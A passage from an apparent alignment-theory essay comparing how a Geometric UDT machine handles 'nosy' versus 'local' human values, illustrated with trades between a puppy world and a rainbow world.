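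The drawback is that the machine ignores any nosy values people actually have. In the first trading example, it would produce 90 puppies in the puppy world, although people with nosy values would rather have 180 in the rainbow world. The woman who opposes slavery might also object that the machine would help to enslave people in a world where everyone approved of slavery. She has a point, but her objection applies to an updateful machine too, because it is an objection to making a machine serve whatever values people happen to have.

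Builders who can't tell whether human values are nosy could include nosy and local versions of each hypothesis in a Geometric UDT machine. Suppose the machine can find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, but not whether those values are nosy. Making what people value already gives the local versions the most they can get. Any rainbows in the puppy world would be a loss under the local puppy hypothesis, and likewise for puppies in the rainbow world under the local rainbow hypothesis. Every trade between worlds therefore fails, and the machine makes what people value, just as it would if the builders had given it local preferences.
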